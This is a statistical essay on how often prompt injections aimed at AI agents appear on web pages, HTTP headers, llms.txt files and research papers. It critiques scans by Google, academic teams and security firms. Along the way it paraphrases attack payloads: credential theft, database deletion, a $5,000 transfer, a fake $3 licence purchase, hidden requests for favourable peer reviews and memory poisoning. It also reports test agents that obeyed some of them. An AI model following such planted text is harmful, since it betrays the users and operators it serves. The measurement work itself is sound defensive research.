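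Most of what Google found was unsophisticated, and it attributes much of it to individual website authors running experiments or playing pranks. SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low* describes attempted theft through instructions to gather credentials and network addresses and send them to an email account. But Google did not see significant use of the more advanced data-theft techniques that security researchers had published in 2025, and concluded that attackers had not yet adopted them at scale. The most elaborate text Google describes was promotional and seemed to come from automated search-marketing software.

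A search for popular phrases would tend to find unsophisticated injections even if sophisticated ones were also present, because well-known lines are easy to detect and a capable attacker has good reason to avoid them. Google acknowledges that its approach might miss uncommon wordings. The scan is good evidence that many of the injections on public pages are crude, but much weaker evidence that skilled attackers are absent.

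Khodayari and colleagues also found many attempts at disruption and very few at theft. The agreement is reassuring about how the two teams classified what they found, but less so about what they missed, because both searched the same archive for similar kinds of phrases.

### A 32% rise without a base

Google repeated its scan on several snapshots and found that detections in its malicious category, which covers theft and destruction, rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It reports no other number, including the count for either month, and does not say whether it counted passages, pages or hosts.

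Unlike a count, a ratio of two counts can be correct even if the search misses nine injections in ten, as long as it misses the same share each time. Suppose there are N₁ malicious injections in November and N₂ in February, and Google's search finds a share r of them in both months. Google then detects r × N₁ and r × N₂, and r cancels out when it divides the second by the first. If r falls because authors are moving to new wordings, the ratio understates the growth, and if r rises because more of them are copying a famous phrase, the ratio overstates it.

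The two snapshots also have to be comparable. If the first crawl had 2.3 billion pages and the second had 2.6 billion, the number of matches would rise by 13% even if the web had not changed. Google does not say whether it adjusted for size. Each crawl covers a somewhat different set of pages.

Without the starting count, we can't tell whether a 32% rise could be chance. If the detections are independent, the standard error of the difference between two counts is about the square root of their sum.

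| Detections in November | Detections in February | Rise | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 33 | 32% | 1.1 |
| 100 | 132 | 32% | 2.1 |
| 2,500 | 3,300 | 32% | 10.5 |

A difference usually has to be about two standard errors to count as statistically significant, which here requires roughly 90 detections in the first month. If Google counted pages, the first-month count would have to be several times larger, because one site can repeat an injection on dozens of pages and those detections would not be independent. For example, a single new site with 30 affected pages could account for the whole increase from a first-month count of 94.

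Figures from Khodayari and colleagues give some idea of how many pages a 32% rise might involve. In Common Crawl data covering 1.2 billion pages, they found commands that would damage a system or requests for confidential data, the nearest equivalents to Google's malicious category, on at most 151 pages. A 32% rise would add about 48 pages, taking the rate from 0.13 to 0.17 per million. The two teams drew their categories differently, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows that the absolute rate can remain tiny after a substantial relative rise.

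The 32% figure is therefore compatible with real growth, and Google may well be right that interest in these attacks is increasing. On its own, the figure can't show how common malicious injections are or whether the growth will last, since it compares only two months. News outlets tended to present it with more confidence. Help Net Security called it a sharp uptick and wrote of a web slowly filling up with traps. In *Google Says Prompt Injection Moving From Theory Into Real Abuse*, Search Engine World recommended Google's 23 April 2026 post as required reading for search specialists who work on AI visibility.

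Trends are even harder to interpret when a search doesn't filter out educational pages. The web-data company Dataprovider.com reports in an undated post, *Hidden prompts in HTML*, that it searched its own database for a well-known override phrase. It found dozens of active sites that address AI systems, and a rise in matching hostnames that began in July 2024 and continued through 2025. The post gives no monthly counts and doesn't mention checking whether pages were only quoting the phrase. The company links the rise to the spread of AI browsers and to widespread discussion of prompt injection among security specialists. But such discussion would by itself increase the number of matches, because articles that warn about the phrase also contain it. Google's three-stage filter is meant to separate such articles from actual injections.

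### Later scans

No one appears to have published a comparable count of whole pages from a later archive. The abstract of Khodayari's September 2026 talk on the study repeats the April figures. The newer searches of Common Crawl data are narrower, such as Andrews's scan of headers and Common Crawl's own analysis of llms.txt files. The only published rate for web pages in general is therefore still for October 2025, before the period when Google saw its increase.

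Google said in April that it would study social media separately, because people had already observed injections there and Common Crawl skips sites that require a login or block crawlers. That study does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026. It would need another data source, and its results would not extend the Common Crawl series unless Google also published the number of posts it searched.

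## What an archive count misses and repeats

Khodayari and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound. This holds for the number of injections, because Common Crawl leaves out much of the web and a phrase search misses some injections in the archived pages. The rate of about 8 pages per million is less certain to be a lower bound, because pages outside the archive might carry fewer injections than the archived ones. The rate also depends heavily on a few sites that repeat one line on hundreds of pages.

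### How Common Crawl chooses pages

Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, takes addresses from links on public pages and from sitemaps, the files in which site owners list their own pages. It finds far more than it can fetch. Sebastian Nagel, an engineer at Common Crawl, told Stegrell (2023), in *Mixture of questions*, a thread on the project's mailing list, that a domain's rank determines how many of its addresses the crawler samples. The rank is based on harmonic centrality, which Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics* defines as

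H(v) = sum of 1/d(v,u) over all other domains u

where d(v,u) is the distance between domains v and u, counted in links. A domain one link away adds 1 to the score, and a domain four links away adds a quarter. Common Crawl considers this measure harder than PageRank to inflate with artificial links.

Most sites therefore contribute only a few pages. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 71 of the crawls to measure how much of the web AI has written. The least-linked 99% of domains held about 70% of the pages with enough text to analyse, at a median of 9 to 28 pages per domain. Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* also describes the dataset as a sample that rarely includes a whole site.

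A crawl that saves only some of a site's pages is more likely to capture text that the site repeats on every page. Suppose the crawler saves 20 pages of a site that has 1,000. A line in the site's footer will enter the archive, but a line on a single page has only a 2% chance. If the 20 pages are a fair sample of the site, the page rate is still correct on average. The host count is too low because it misses most hosts that have only one affected page.

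Common Crawl does not log in to websites or go behind paywalls, so some content never enters the archive. Replying to Nayak (2025) in *Inquiry Regarding Web Crawling Practices and Access Permissions*, Greg Lindahl of Common Crawl added that CCBot sends no cookies and cannot notice a paywall that depends on JavaScript, which implies that it does not run a page's scripts. If so, the archive would lack comments, reviews or listings that a script loads after the page opens, although a browsing agent might well read them.

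Common Crawl also cuts off long files. Raising the limit from 1 to 5 MiB reduced the share of truncated HTML pages from 2.2% to 0.04%, and of truncated PDFs from 25.7% to 6.8%, according to *March 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Nagel and Vaughan, 2025). Truncation can have affected very few web pages in the October 2025 scan, but a trend measured across March 2025 would partly reflect the new limit. Common Crawl also reports that a faulty exclusion list kept a number of domains out of certain crawls between September 2022 and October 2023. A researcher who found more injections in 2024 than in 2023 would first have to rule out the faulty list as the cause.

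Khodayari and colleagues read only about half of the crawl's files, but the order of the files matters less than it might have. According to the mailing-list thread *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project*, Common Crawl divides each crawl into 100 segments and scatters each segment's pages pseudorandomly over its files. However, it keeps up to 100 or 200 addresses from one host together in a segment. If the scan covered roughly the first half of the segments, it included most small sites either entirely or not at all. The totals fit this, since the scan covered 46% of the crawl's pages and 53% of its hosts. Page-by-page sampling would have reached a larger share of the hosts.

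The sampling frame, the list or archive a study draws from, can change a rate far more than any of these details. *You Get What You Sample* (2026) compares the share of domains with the same security weaknesses in Common Crawl and in Tranco, a ranking of popular sites. Faulty content-type settings affected 16.43% of domains in Common Crawl and 0.44% in Tranco, a 37-fold difference. For clickjacking, in which an attacker tricks visitors into clicking on something they can't see, the shares were 18.48% and 9.69%.

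Nobody can say what share of the web Common Crawl holds. Its director has called the web "practically infinite", and someone replying in the thread *Which percentage of the web is contained in common crawl?* asked for independent measurements of the selection choices. Common Crawl publishes statistics describing each crawl, but *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (2026) points out that they do not model what the crawl samples.

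### Sites that refuse the crawler

Site owners can use a robots.txt file to tell named crawlers which pages not to fetch, and Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, obeys it. For example, Common Crawl collected pages from the New York Times until the newspaper blocked CCBot, as Lindahl told Zhang (2025) in *Questions on News Common Crawl data*.

This gap matters for injections because many of them come from site owners who object to AI systems. In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) measured how the gap affects estimates of a related behaviour, opting out of AI training. The study drew 10,000 domains at random from the Slovak registry, of which 7,787 responded. Only 2,010 of those were on the list of Slovak domains in Common Crawl's recent archives. Of the listed sites, 2.94% opted out, compared with 4.78% of the unlisted ones. An estimate based on Common Crawl would have understated the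 opt-out rate by about a third.

The difference came from sites that block CCBot. Opt-outs that do not name CCBot were about as common on the list as off it (2.59% and 2.03%, a difference that could be chance). The archive therefore under-represents owners who object to AI only to the extent that they also block CCBot. There is no published figure for how many sites with injections block it. If a third did, the true number of sites with injections would be one and a half times the number that an archive could contain.

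The measured share of sites that block CCBot depends on the denominator. AnswerIndex's *Six days on, blocking barely moved and llms.txt is flat* (2026), which covers the 10,000 most popular sites in Tranco, first gave the share as 26.1%. Four days later, AnswerIndex changed the figure to 17.8% without collecting new data.

The change concerned 715 sites that AnswerIndex had counted as blocking every crawler because their servers refused the request for robots.txt. But the robots.txt standard treats a refusal as a missing file, which leaves a crawler free to fetch the site's pages. AnswerIndex therefore removed these sites from both the numerator and the denominator.

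| Treatment of the 715 sites | Sites blocking CCBot | Denominator | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as blocking (original) | about 1,849 | 7,083 | 26.1% |
| Left out (restated) | about 1,134 | 6,368 | 17.8% |
| Counted as allowing | about 1,134 | 7,083 | 16.0% |

AnswerIndex did not publish the last row, though it is the most literal reading of the standard. The correction has a larger effect for crawlers that few sites block. For OpenAI's search crawler, it reduced the share from 16.2% to 6.7%, because the 715 sites accounted for more than half of the apparent blocks.

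The restated figure better measures what site owners declare in robots.txt, but the original may be closer to measuring what an archive lacks. A server that refuses an automated request for robots.txt may well refuse requests for its pages too, leaving nothing to archive. Like the restated figure, the injection rate leaves out such pages, since pages that Common Crawl could not fetch are in neither its numerator nor its denominator.

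### Injections that the phrases do not match

Even within the archive, Khodayari and colleagues expect their search to miss unfamiliar or disguised wordings, manipulation without an explicit command, languages other than English, and text inside images, which can reach agents that work from screenshots. The language gap could be large. Common Crawl considers English overrepresented in its data, yet Visokay and colleagues found no English on 37.3% of the pages they could analyse from August 2026. English override phrases do turn up on such pages, but the search would miss a Spanish or Chinese translation.

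The standard correction divides the confirmed count by recall, the share of all injections that the search finds. For the 9,676 confirmed pages, a recall of 80% would imply about 12,100 affected pages, and a recall of 10% about 97,000.

Suppose a team estimates recall by checking a million random pages that the search did not flag, and finds 2 injections. Scaled up to 1.2 billion pages, that implies about 2,400 missed pages and a recall of 80%. But because the count is so small, its 95% interval is wide, from 0.24 to 7.2. The number of missed pages could therefore be anywhere from roughly 290 to 8,700, and recall anywhere from 53% to 97%.

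Lawenda checked his opt-out detector with less work. He looked only at the 7.49% of unflagged sites that contained words an opt-out would need. A language model labelled 100 of them and found one missed opt-out. The upper 95% limit on the share of these sites with a missed opt-out is therefore 5.45%, and 5.45% of 7.49% is 0.41% of all sites. Since the detector had found opt-outs on 1.33% of sites, its recall was at least 1.33/(1.33 + 0.41), or 76%.

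The same approach would make a check on injections much more practical. Suppose 1% of unflagged pages contain words that name or address an AI system. To show that recall is at least 76%, a team would have to show that no more than about 2.5 unflagged pages per million contain a missed injection. If all the missed injections are within that 1%, the limit there is 250 per million. By the rule of three, a random sample of 12,000 pages from the 1% would be enough if none contained an injection, compared with 1.2 million from all unflagged pages. The guarantee covers only injections that contain one of the chosen words, so the word list would have to be broad and in many languages.

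Recall measured on a ready-made collection of injections can be too high if the detector was built from the same or similar examples. Visokay and colleagues found that one of their detectors of AI-written English text had a recall of 89.9% when the test included material related to its training data, and 72.5% when it didn't. Using the higher figure would have made AI-written text look about 20% rarer than it was. A phrase list has the same problem if researchers test it on the published examples they compiled it from.

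Their study also corrects for false alarms, which is necessary when nobody checks the flagged pages by hand. In its simplest form, the correction is

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

The same detector had a false-alarm rate of 4.5% on English-only pages. If it flagged 30% of such pages, the corrected share would be (0.30 − 0.045)/(0.725 − 0.045), or 37.5%. This correction works for AI-written text because it is common, appearing on about 24% of pages in August 2026 by their estimate. Injections are too rare for this method, since an error of a tenth of a percentage point in the false-alarm rate would be more than 100 times the reported injection rate. Once people have checked the matches and removed the false alarms, the count only needs to be divided by recall.

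### Estimating the total from two searches

A second search can also give an estimate of recall. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from counts of wild animals. If one search finds n₁ injections, another finds n₂, and m of them are in both, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose the first search finds 800 injections and the second finds 500, including 400 that the first also found. The first search's recall appears to be 400/500, or 80%, so the total is 800/0.8, or 1,000. The two searches together found 900, which leaves about 100 that both missed.

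The reasoning requires the searches to be independent, meaning that the second search is no more likely to miss an injection because the first one missed it. Two detectors built on the same phrase list are not independent. For example, among 2,000 injections, two such detectors might each find 80% of the 1,000 with familiar wording and 10% of the 1,000 with new wording.

| | Familiar wording | New wording | Total |
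|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Found by each detector | 800 | 100 | 900 |
| Found by both | 640 | 10 | 650 |

The formula gives 900 × 900/650, or about 1,250, which is nearly 40% too low. If neither detector could find any of the new wordings, the estimate would be exactly 1,000, and the data would contain no evidence of the other half.

*Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (Paris, Paris and Baumann, 2026) recounts how Lawrence and Giles estimated the size of the indexable web in 1998 from the overlap between six search engines. They warned that their figure was a lower bound because the engines tended to find the same pages. A 2004 reanalysis that allowed for some pages being easier to find than others produced a figure about 2.5 times as high.

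Combining different kinds of detectors reduces the errors they share but doesn't eliminate them. Visokay and colleagues paired a classifier trained on labelled examples with a method that measures how predictable a text is. On pages from before 2022, when almost any flag was a false alarm, the two flagged 5,278 pages in common, close to the 5,422 expected by chance. On AI-written test texts, however, their misses had a correlation of 0.27, so they tended to miss the same texts. The researchers left out of their estimate a third detector, from the same developer as the classifier, whose misses had a correlation of 0.43 with the classifier's.

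For injections, the obvious scans to compare are Google's and the one by Khodayari and colleagues. Outsiders cannot count the overlap because Google published no list of its matches. Even with a list, the comparison would be less informative because the two searches used similar phrases.

The host counts from Khodayari and colleagues allow a rough estimate. They found 285 affected hosts in Common Crawl, and 1,700 and 155 in two services that find servers by scanning addresses. These counts add up to 2,140, but only 2,042 hosts are distinct, so at most 98 can be in both Common Crawl and the scanning services. The formula then gives at least 285 × 1,855/98, or about 5,400 hosts. This figure is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true number. The shared phrases make it too low, while the difference in reach makes it too high, because Common Crawl favours well-linked sites and address scans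 also find servers that nothing links to.

Paris and colleagues used similar reasoning to estimate how much of its target a single archive covers. If each crawl captures a share c of the available addresses, and a share α of the addresses survives each year, then the share of one crawl's addresses that reappears t years later should be about c × α^t. They fitted this curve to 15 crawls of German university websites and estimated that each crawl captured 46% of the available addresses and that 73% of addresses survived each year. They suggest trying the method on Common Crawl. The method assumes that crawls sample addresses roughly uniformly, but a crawler that allots pages by domain rank does not.

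### Many pages from a few decisions

Injections also come in clusters, because one person can put the same line on a thousand pages or servers. Six of the ten most common templates in Khodayari and colleagues' combined data show how uneven the distribution is.

| What the template asks for | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed string, repeated without end | 1,019 | 1,018 |
| A story on a given topic | 1,463 | 2 |
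| A fixed string, once | 548 | 1 |
| Trust in the page above all other sources | 540 | 1 |
| Removal of certain content and a fixed message | 458 | 1 |
| Sending the user to another site | 359 | 1 |
| All injections in the combined data | 11,722 | 2,042 |

The first template appears on half of all affected hosts but only 9% of the pages. The other five account for up to 3,368 pages, or 29%, on at most six hosts. (The true number of pages may be lower, because a page with two templates appears in two rows.) If the operators of those six hosts deleted their lines, the page count could fall by more than a quarter, while the host count would fall by at most 0.3%. Removing the first template could cut the host count by up to half and the page count by about 9% at most.

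Common Crawl has only 285 affected hosts in total, so at least 733 of the 1,018 hosts with the first template must come from Censys and Shodan. The template therefore affects the description of the combined data much more than the published rate. The other five templates probably do affect the rate, because Censys and Shodan found only about one page per host.

Clustering also makes the rate less precise than the number of pages suggests. If the 9,676 pages were independent, the 95% margin of error would be 2%. But a site enters the archive with many of its affected pages at once. In that case, the standard error of the total is roughly the square root of the sum of the squared page counts per host:

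standard error ≈ √(x₁² + x₂² + x₃² + …)

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the numbers of affected pages on each host. The six hosts alone contribute about 1,400 pages to the standard error, even if the two story sites have equal shares. The margin is then at least 29%, so a different but equally good crawl might have given anything from about 6 to 10 pages per million. Most hosts matter little here. In the combined data, 68% have a single injection, and only 16 have more than 100.

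Double counting is a minor problem within one crawl, where Nagel put duplicate addresses at about 0.5% in 2023, but it becomes serious when someone adds up several crawls. The October 2025 crawl contained 2.61 billion pages, including 747 million that Common Crawl had never visited before. The other 71% had addresses from earlier crawls, so adding two monthly counts would count many injections twice.

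### How long injections stay

To find out how long injections last, Khodayari and colleagues looked up the 9,676 Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive, which keeps dated copies of web pages. They searched for copies made within a week of three dates before the October 2025 crawl and ran the same detection on each copy.

| Time before October 2025 | Pages with an archived copy | Copies with an injection | Share of copies | Share of all 9,676 pages |
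|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9,236 | 8,600 | 93.1% | 88.9% |
| 6 months | 8,896 | 6,877 | 77.3% | 71.1% |
| 12 months | 8,620 | 5,672 | 65.8% | 58.6% |

They conclude that injections are highly durable. The published percentages leave out pages without an archived copy, which they say were mostly new or short-lived. A page that did not yet exist cannot have carried an injection, so the last column is probably the better guide to how many pages were already affected. By that measure, 59% were affected a year earlier.

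Clustering may affect this result too. The number of pages with an injection rose by 1,723 between the six-month and three-month dates, more than in the preceding six months. Many sites could have started using injections in the spring of 2025, or two or three large sites could have changed their page design.

The researchers also checked forward in time and found much faster change. When they opened the affected pages in January 2026 to test visibility, 1,583 of the 4,608 injections in ordinary HTML elements (34%) were gone. They mention expired listings, changed forms and deleted content as explanations. Some sites may also have shown the automated browser a different page, although the team reloaded the pages in a normal browser to check for this.

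Looking back from October 2025 overstates how long injections typically last, because the list omits any injection removed before then. Suppose 100 injections are permanent, and another 100 appear each month and vanish a month later. A snapshot on any given day would include 200 injections, half of which were already there a year before. But 1,300 injections existed during that year, and 1,200 of them lasted only a month. The snapshot includes every permanent injection but only a twelfth of the brief ones.

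This survivor bias doesn't explain the whole contrast between the two checks. If injections appeared and vanished at steady rates, those present in October would be as likely to be gone three months later as to have been absent three months earlier. The rest of the contrast probably comes from what each check covered. The backward check included all the Common Crawl pages, thousands of them with injections in HTTP headers, which a server may send unchanged for years. The forward check covered only text in HTML elements, which can disappear when job advertisements expire or people edit pages. The researchers did not report whether the other 10,779 injections were still there. If all of them were, the loss across all 15,387 would be 10%, close to the 11% of pages that had no known injection three months before the crawl.

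Pages also appear and disappear. On the German university sites, about 27% of addresses disappeared each year. If the affected pages had a similar turnover, roughly a quarter of them would be less than a year old even if nobody had ever added an injection to an existing page. The share without a known injection a year earlier is higher, at 41%, but the difference is too small to show that injections are a sudden development.

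To estimate lifetimes properly, researchers would start with injections that first appear in one monthly crawl and follow each of them forward. Common Crawl alone is not enough, because it does not save the same pages every month, and an injection on a skipped page would look as if someone had removed it. Researchers would have to fetch the missing pages themselves.

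## Narrower counts: headers, site files, research papers and security firms

A study of one channel, such as HTTP headers or a single kind of file, covers far less text than a scan of whole pages, so researchers can examine all the text in it addressed to AI systems, including text that matches no known attack phrase. The counts published so far suggest that most such text is harmless. Security companies have described more alarming cases from their own data, but it is much harder to calculate a rate from them.

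### HTTP headers

In a study for Signals Corps, which sells software for monitoring and restricting AI agents, Andrews searched the headers of 217,097,223 responses, a tenth of Common Crawl's September 2026 crawl. He or she found 7,959 sites that sent at least one header written for AI systems. On 7,271 of these sites, the header pointed to another resource, usually the site's llms.txt file. Only 30 sites, about one in 265 of those that address AI systems, attempted a prompt injection, and 22 of those attempts were pranks.

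In *Шутки кончились, пошли эксплойты*, an article for the Russian news site SecurityLab, Antipov (2026) describes some of the more serious headers. Two sites supplied an invented score of 94% for a job candidate, and another asked the model to send its name to an outside address. A security research project set a trap that invited agents to run a command. Antipov adds that Signals Corps found no mass malicious campaign and rates the current threat as low. This seems credible, because a company that sells protection has little to gain from playing down a threat.

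A header's name is weak evidence of its purpose. Andrews found 283 header names used for text aimed at AI systems, but the search keywords also matched headers on 1,709 sites where the text was not meant for AI readers. A detector that relied on names alone would have wrongly flagged 910 of those sites. Even if it also caught all 7,959 relevant sites, only about one in 300 flagged sites would be attempting an injection.

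Thirty sites can be consistent with the 7,887 header injections that Khodayari and colleagues reported six months earlier, because the 7,887 are instances, and one server can send the same header with every page. Of these, 2,479 come from Censys and Shodan, which a scan of Common Crawl does not cover. The other 5,408 come from Common Crawl, and Khodayari and colleagues attribute them to site operators. Operators' injections of all kinds appear on only 179 hosts in that data, so the closest comparison is 30 sites against at most 179 hosts with injected headers, and one site may have several hosts.

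The acceptance rules also differ. Khodayari and colleagues accepted any header that contained one of their phrases, while Andrews sorted headers by purpose. Some headers fall between her categories and theirs. For example, two sites sent strings named after Anthropic's test triggers in headers whose names complain about AI, and another used its error pages to warn hacking agents away. At least 519 of the 7,959 sites sent something other than a pointer, a record of whether the visitor was an AI bot, or an injection attempt. A looser definition could raise the count of 30 considerably. But the difference in rules probably explains less of the gap than the difference in units, because most of these other headers are unlikely to contain a phrase built to override instructions.

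### Scaling up from a tenth of a crawl

The scan covered a tenth of the crawl, so multiplying the number of affected pages by ten gives an estimate for the full crawl. Multiplying the 30 sites by ten can overestimate the number of sites, because a site is counted if the sample includes any one of its affected pages. If a site has k such pages in the full crawl and each page has a one-in-ten chance of selection, the chance of finding the site is 1 − 0.9ᵏ.

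| Affected pages in the full crawl | Chance that a 10% sample finds the site | Sites in the full crawl per site found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10 |
| 5 | 41% | 2.4 |
| 10 | 65% | 1.5 |
| 30 | 96% | 1.04 |

The full crawl would contain about 300 such sites if each of the 30 had a single affected page, but little more than 30 if each sent the header with dozens of pages. An estimate would need the number of affected pages on each site, so that sites with a smaller chance of selection could count for more.

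The table also assumes that the sample picks pages independently. The crawl's 100 segments keep a small site's pages together, so if the sample consisted of ten segments, multiplying by ten would be roughly correct for small sites, however many affected pages they had. A sample that took some files from every segment would match the table's results more closely.

Either way, the results of the two header scans are compatible. Khodayari and colleagues read a share of their crawl about 4.6 times as large as the share read in the September 2026 scan. A sample of that size from the September 2026 crawl should contain between 30 and about 140 sites with header injections, depending on how the pages cluster. Their data contain at most 179 hosts with header injections. These figures are too uncertain to be evidence that header injections became more or less common between the two crawls.

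A header can influence an agent only if the software that fetches the page passes it to the model. Andrews tested three Claude models in Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, and found that everyday tasks such as checking whether a site was online exposed them to the headers. By default, the models did not act on the injected text, but they followed it in seven of the nine runs in which the user had told them to take instructions from the site. Nine runs are too few to estimate a rate, but they suggest that a planted header's effect depends heavily on how much authority the user gives the site.

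### llms.txt files

Most web samples depend on links, but Common Crawl's study of llms.txt files came closer to sampling hosts at random. For the July 2026 crawl, Common Crawl requested the file from a random sample of hosts that its crawler had recently fetched successfully, whether or not anything linked to the file. It also added 27,394 hosts already known to have one. Of the 4.9 million addresses the crawler tried for the main file, 11.72% returned text. The known hosts could have raised that rate by at most about half a percentage point.

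Even this simple figure depends on which websites are counted. Common Crawl cites earlier estimates of adoption that range from under 0.005% of all websites (Sistrix, a search-data company) to 28% of 137,210 domains (Ahrefs, a competitor). The Web Almanac, an annual survey of web technology, put adoption at about 2% in 2025. Growth in adoption may explain part of the spread, but each company's choice of domains probably explains much more.

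The injection rate depends just as much on the denominator. Common Crawl's staff identified four genuine injections, or 7 per million files. The rate is below one per million across the 4.9 million addresses tried, because most hosts have no such file. The lower rate measures how common these injections are among hosts, and the higher one measures how likely an agent is to encounter one once it has found a file to read. With only four cases, the 95% interval for the higher rate runs from about 2 to 18 per million.

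Two of the four files were protests, and Common Crawl's *What is actually inside llms.txt* describes another, which is presented as a training policy but has a summary directing the reader to disregard its instructions and fetch a different address. The site's own author placed the text in every case, so there is no sign here of outsiders inserting instructions into other people's files. Most of the six false matches were technical documents that explain the special markers used in model input.

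Software generated most of these files. Common Crawl traces 68.3% of them to templates, and the website builder Wix alone produced 241,448, or 41%. A single change to Wix's template could add the same line to every Wix file. Template files also dilute any measure of how often people try to steer AI readers.

| Type of instruction | All 584,107 files | About 184,600 files not from templates |
|---|---|---|
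| Mild steering | 3,793 (0.65%) | 3,558 (1.93%) |
| Promotional | 102 (0.02%) | 102 (0.06%) |
| Matched an override pattern | 10 | 7 |

All the promotional instructions are in files that did not come from a template, so their rate among those files is about three times the overall rate. Common Crawl calls this group human-authored, which slightly overstates how much of it people wrote. Across the whole collection, 1.43% of files contain traces of text pasted unedited from an AI assistant, such as an unfilled placeholder for the company's name.

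These are probably undercounts. Common Crawl says its word list has high precision and unknown recall, and Search Engine Journal's *Some Sites Use llms.txt Like robots.txt, Common Crawl Finds* notes that one crawl cannot show whether injections are increasing. A week after its header scan, Signals Corps published a similar count, which Andrews links to. It found injection attempts in the llms.txt responses of two of the 113,457 Common Crawl sites it covered. That is 18 per million, with an interval of about 2 to 64, so the two studies agree as well as such small numbers allow. They may have counted some of the same files.

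Older forms of web spam are far more common in llms.txt files than injections. About 1.2% of the files contain terms from Common Crawl's lists of typical spam subjects, mostly gambling. In 0.37% of files, some of which may also contain those terms, most links point to five or more outside domains, a pattern typical of injected links. Even if only one in ten of the files with spam terms were spam, spam files would outnumber genuine injections by more than 100 to one.

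Some owners also use the files to state rules for crawlers. Search Engine Journal reports that 32 of the files appeared to deny access to Common Crawl's crawler. Common Crawl's staff could check robots.txt for 31 of those sites, and none blocked the crawler outright. The sites remain in the archive despite their owners' objections, and a study that relies on robots.txt to find objectors would miss them.

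There is less evidence that anyone reads the files. Common Crawl reports that Ahrefs found 97% of the files in its sample received no requests. An injection in a file that agents seldom open may matter less than the same text on an ordinary page, even if the two are equally common.

### Research papers

Research papers are a much smaller collection than the web, small enough for a team to search in full. Some scientists use language models to help write peer reviews, and some authors have responded by hiding requests for a favourable review in their manuscripts. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported finding such requests in 17 papers on arXiv, a public archive of scientific preprints. The lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) put the number of papers at 18.

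At the time, arXiv held well over two million papers, so 18 would be fewer than nine per million. But most of those papers date from before anyone used a language model to review them. Measured against the roughly half a million papers submitted in the preceding two years, the rate is about 36 per million. It would be higher still among computer science papers, where most of the known cases occurred.

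Papers have advantages over web pages for counting planted text. White or tiny text in a PDF usually remains in the file as ordinary text, so software can extract it and compare it with what a reader sees on the page. This finds hidden passages without a list of phrases to search for, although people still have to separate instructions from harmless leftovers. The archive also keeps earlier versions of each paper, so a researcher can find an instruction even after the authors have removed it. Repetition distorts a count of papers less than a count of web pages, because each paper usually reflects its own authors' decision.

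The main weakness is that the public preprint may differ from the manuscript that reviewers receive. An author could add the request only to the copy sent to a conference, or remove it before posting the paper. The count should therefore cover submitted manuscripts, which journals and conferences keep confidential. These venues could run the same search on their own submissions and publish how many they checked and how many contained the request.

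### Cases from security companies

Security companies also have telemetry, which is data from their own products and customers' traffic. In March 2026 Unit 42 published an analysis of injections found in the telemetry of Palo Alto Networks, which sells web filters and a protected browser as defences against them. The analysis describes twelve cases in detail and gives the share of detections with each purpose. The most common purpose was to produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%) and getting past automated content moderation (9.5%).

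Unit 42 does not give the number of detections or the number of pages examined, so the 14.2% could represent ten pages or a thousand. It is also a share of the injections the company found, not of the web. In the data from Khodayari and colleagues, the nearest category, commands that would damage a system, makes up only 1% of injections. A company that looks for threats will naturally collect more threatening injections. Repetition also lowers the figure from the archive, where thousands of near-identical requests for nonsense increase the total.

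Unit 42 grades the severity of each injection by the harm it would do if it worked, because the company has little information about which ones succeed. One injection graded critical is a single-line instruction in a page's source code for an AI to delete its database. It may be a real attack or a site owner's joke. The most elaborate case is an advertisement for military glasses with 24 separate injections on one page, all meant to make an AI reviewer approve the ad. This clearly took deliberate effort, but Unit 42 knew of no confirmed success against a working ad-checking system.

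Forcepoint, which sells a service that blocks the affected addresses, published ten cases in April 2026. Sewani explains in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* that they came from a search for four well-known phrases, and warns that security articles are full of the same phrases. The ten are verified examples, and Forcepoint does not present them as a sample.

The labels for some of the ten also depend heavily on who applies them. On one site, hidden text tells AI systems that the copyright owner forbids them to answer questions about the page, and suggests a poem about corn instead. Sewani classes this as a denial-of-service attack and a false claim of authority. Khodayari and colleagues would probably have classed it as data protection, which they treat as defensive. If the site's owner wrote the notice, the claim to speak for the copyright holder may be true.

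Another of Forcepoint's ten cases is an instruction for AI systems to send users to the site itself and then stop. It closely resembles a template that Khodayari and colleagues found 1,262 times on 359 pages of a single host. If it is the same site, one item on Forcepoint's list accounts for 8% of all the injections in the academic study. Both ways of counting are legitimate, but comparing ten cases with 15,387 injections would give a very misleading idea of the difference in scale.

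One site, which asks an agent to transfer $5,000, appears on both Unit 42's and Forcepoint's lists. Capture-recapture, which estimates a total from the overlap between two samples, gives 160 sites from lists of 16 and ten with one in common. But with only one shared site, the 95% interval runs from about 29 to more than 6,000. The estimate would be unsound even with a larger overlap, because the companies chose which cases to publish, and both may have preferred the most striking cases, such as this one.

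In July 2026, Zscaler, which filters companies' internet traffic, described two campaigns. Mascellino reports that one used a fake software documentation page to tell coding agents they had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error. The other impersonated a cryptocurrency service and told agents to treat the fake site as authoritative. In both, the attackers first manipulated search results to rank their sites higher.

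That tactic makes page counts a weaker guide to risk, because an agent that searches for the right software library might open one of these pages every time. Zscaler also tested its own agent on the sites, using 26 language models, and four of the models made the payment. That result is a share of models in one test, and it can't be combined with a page count to estimate how many real agents have paid.

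*Manipulating AI memory for profit* (Microsoft, 2026) covers buttons on company websites that offer to summarise a page with an AI assistant. Each button's link fills in the user's prompt and adds a request to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft calls this AI recommendation poisoning. Over 60 days, its researchers found more than 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. Microsoft sells an AI assistant and security software, so it has an interest in presenting the problem together with its own protections.

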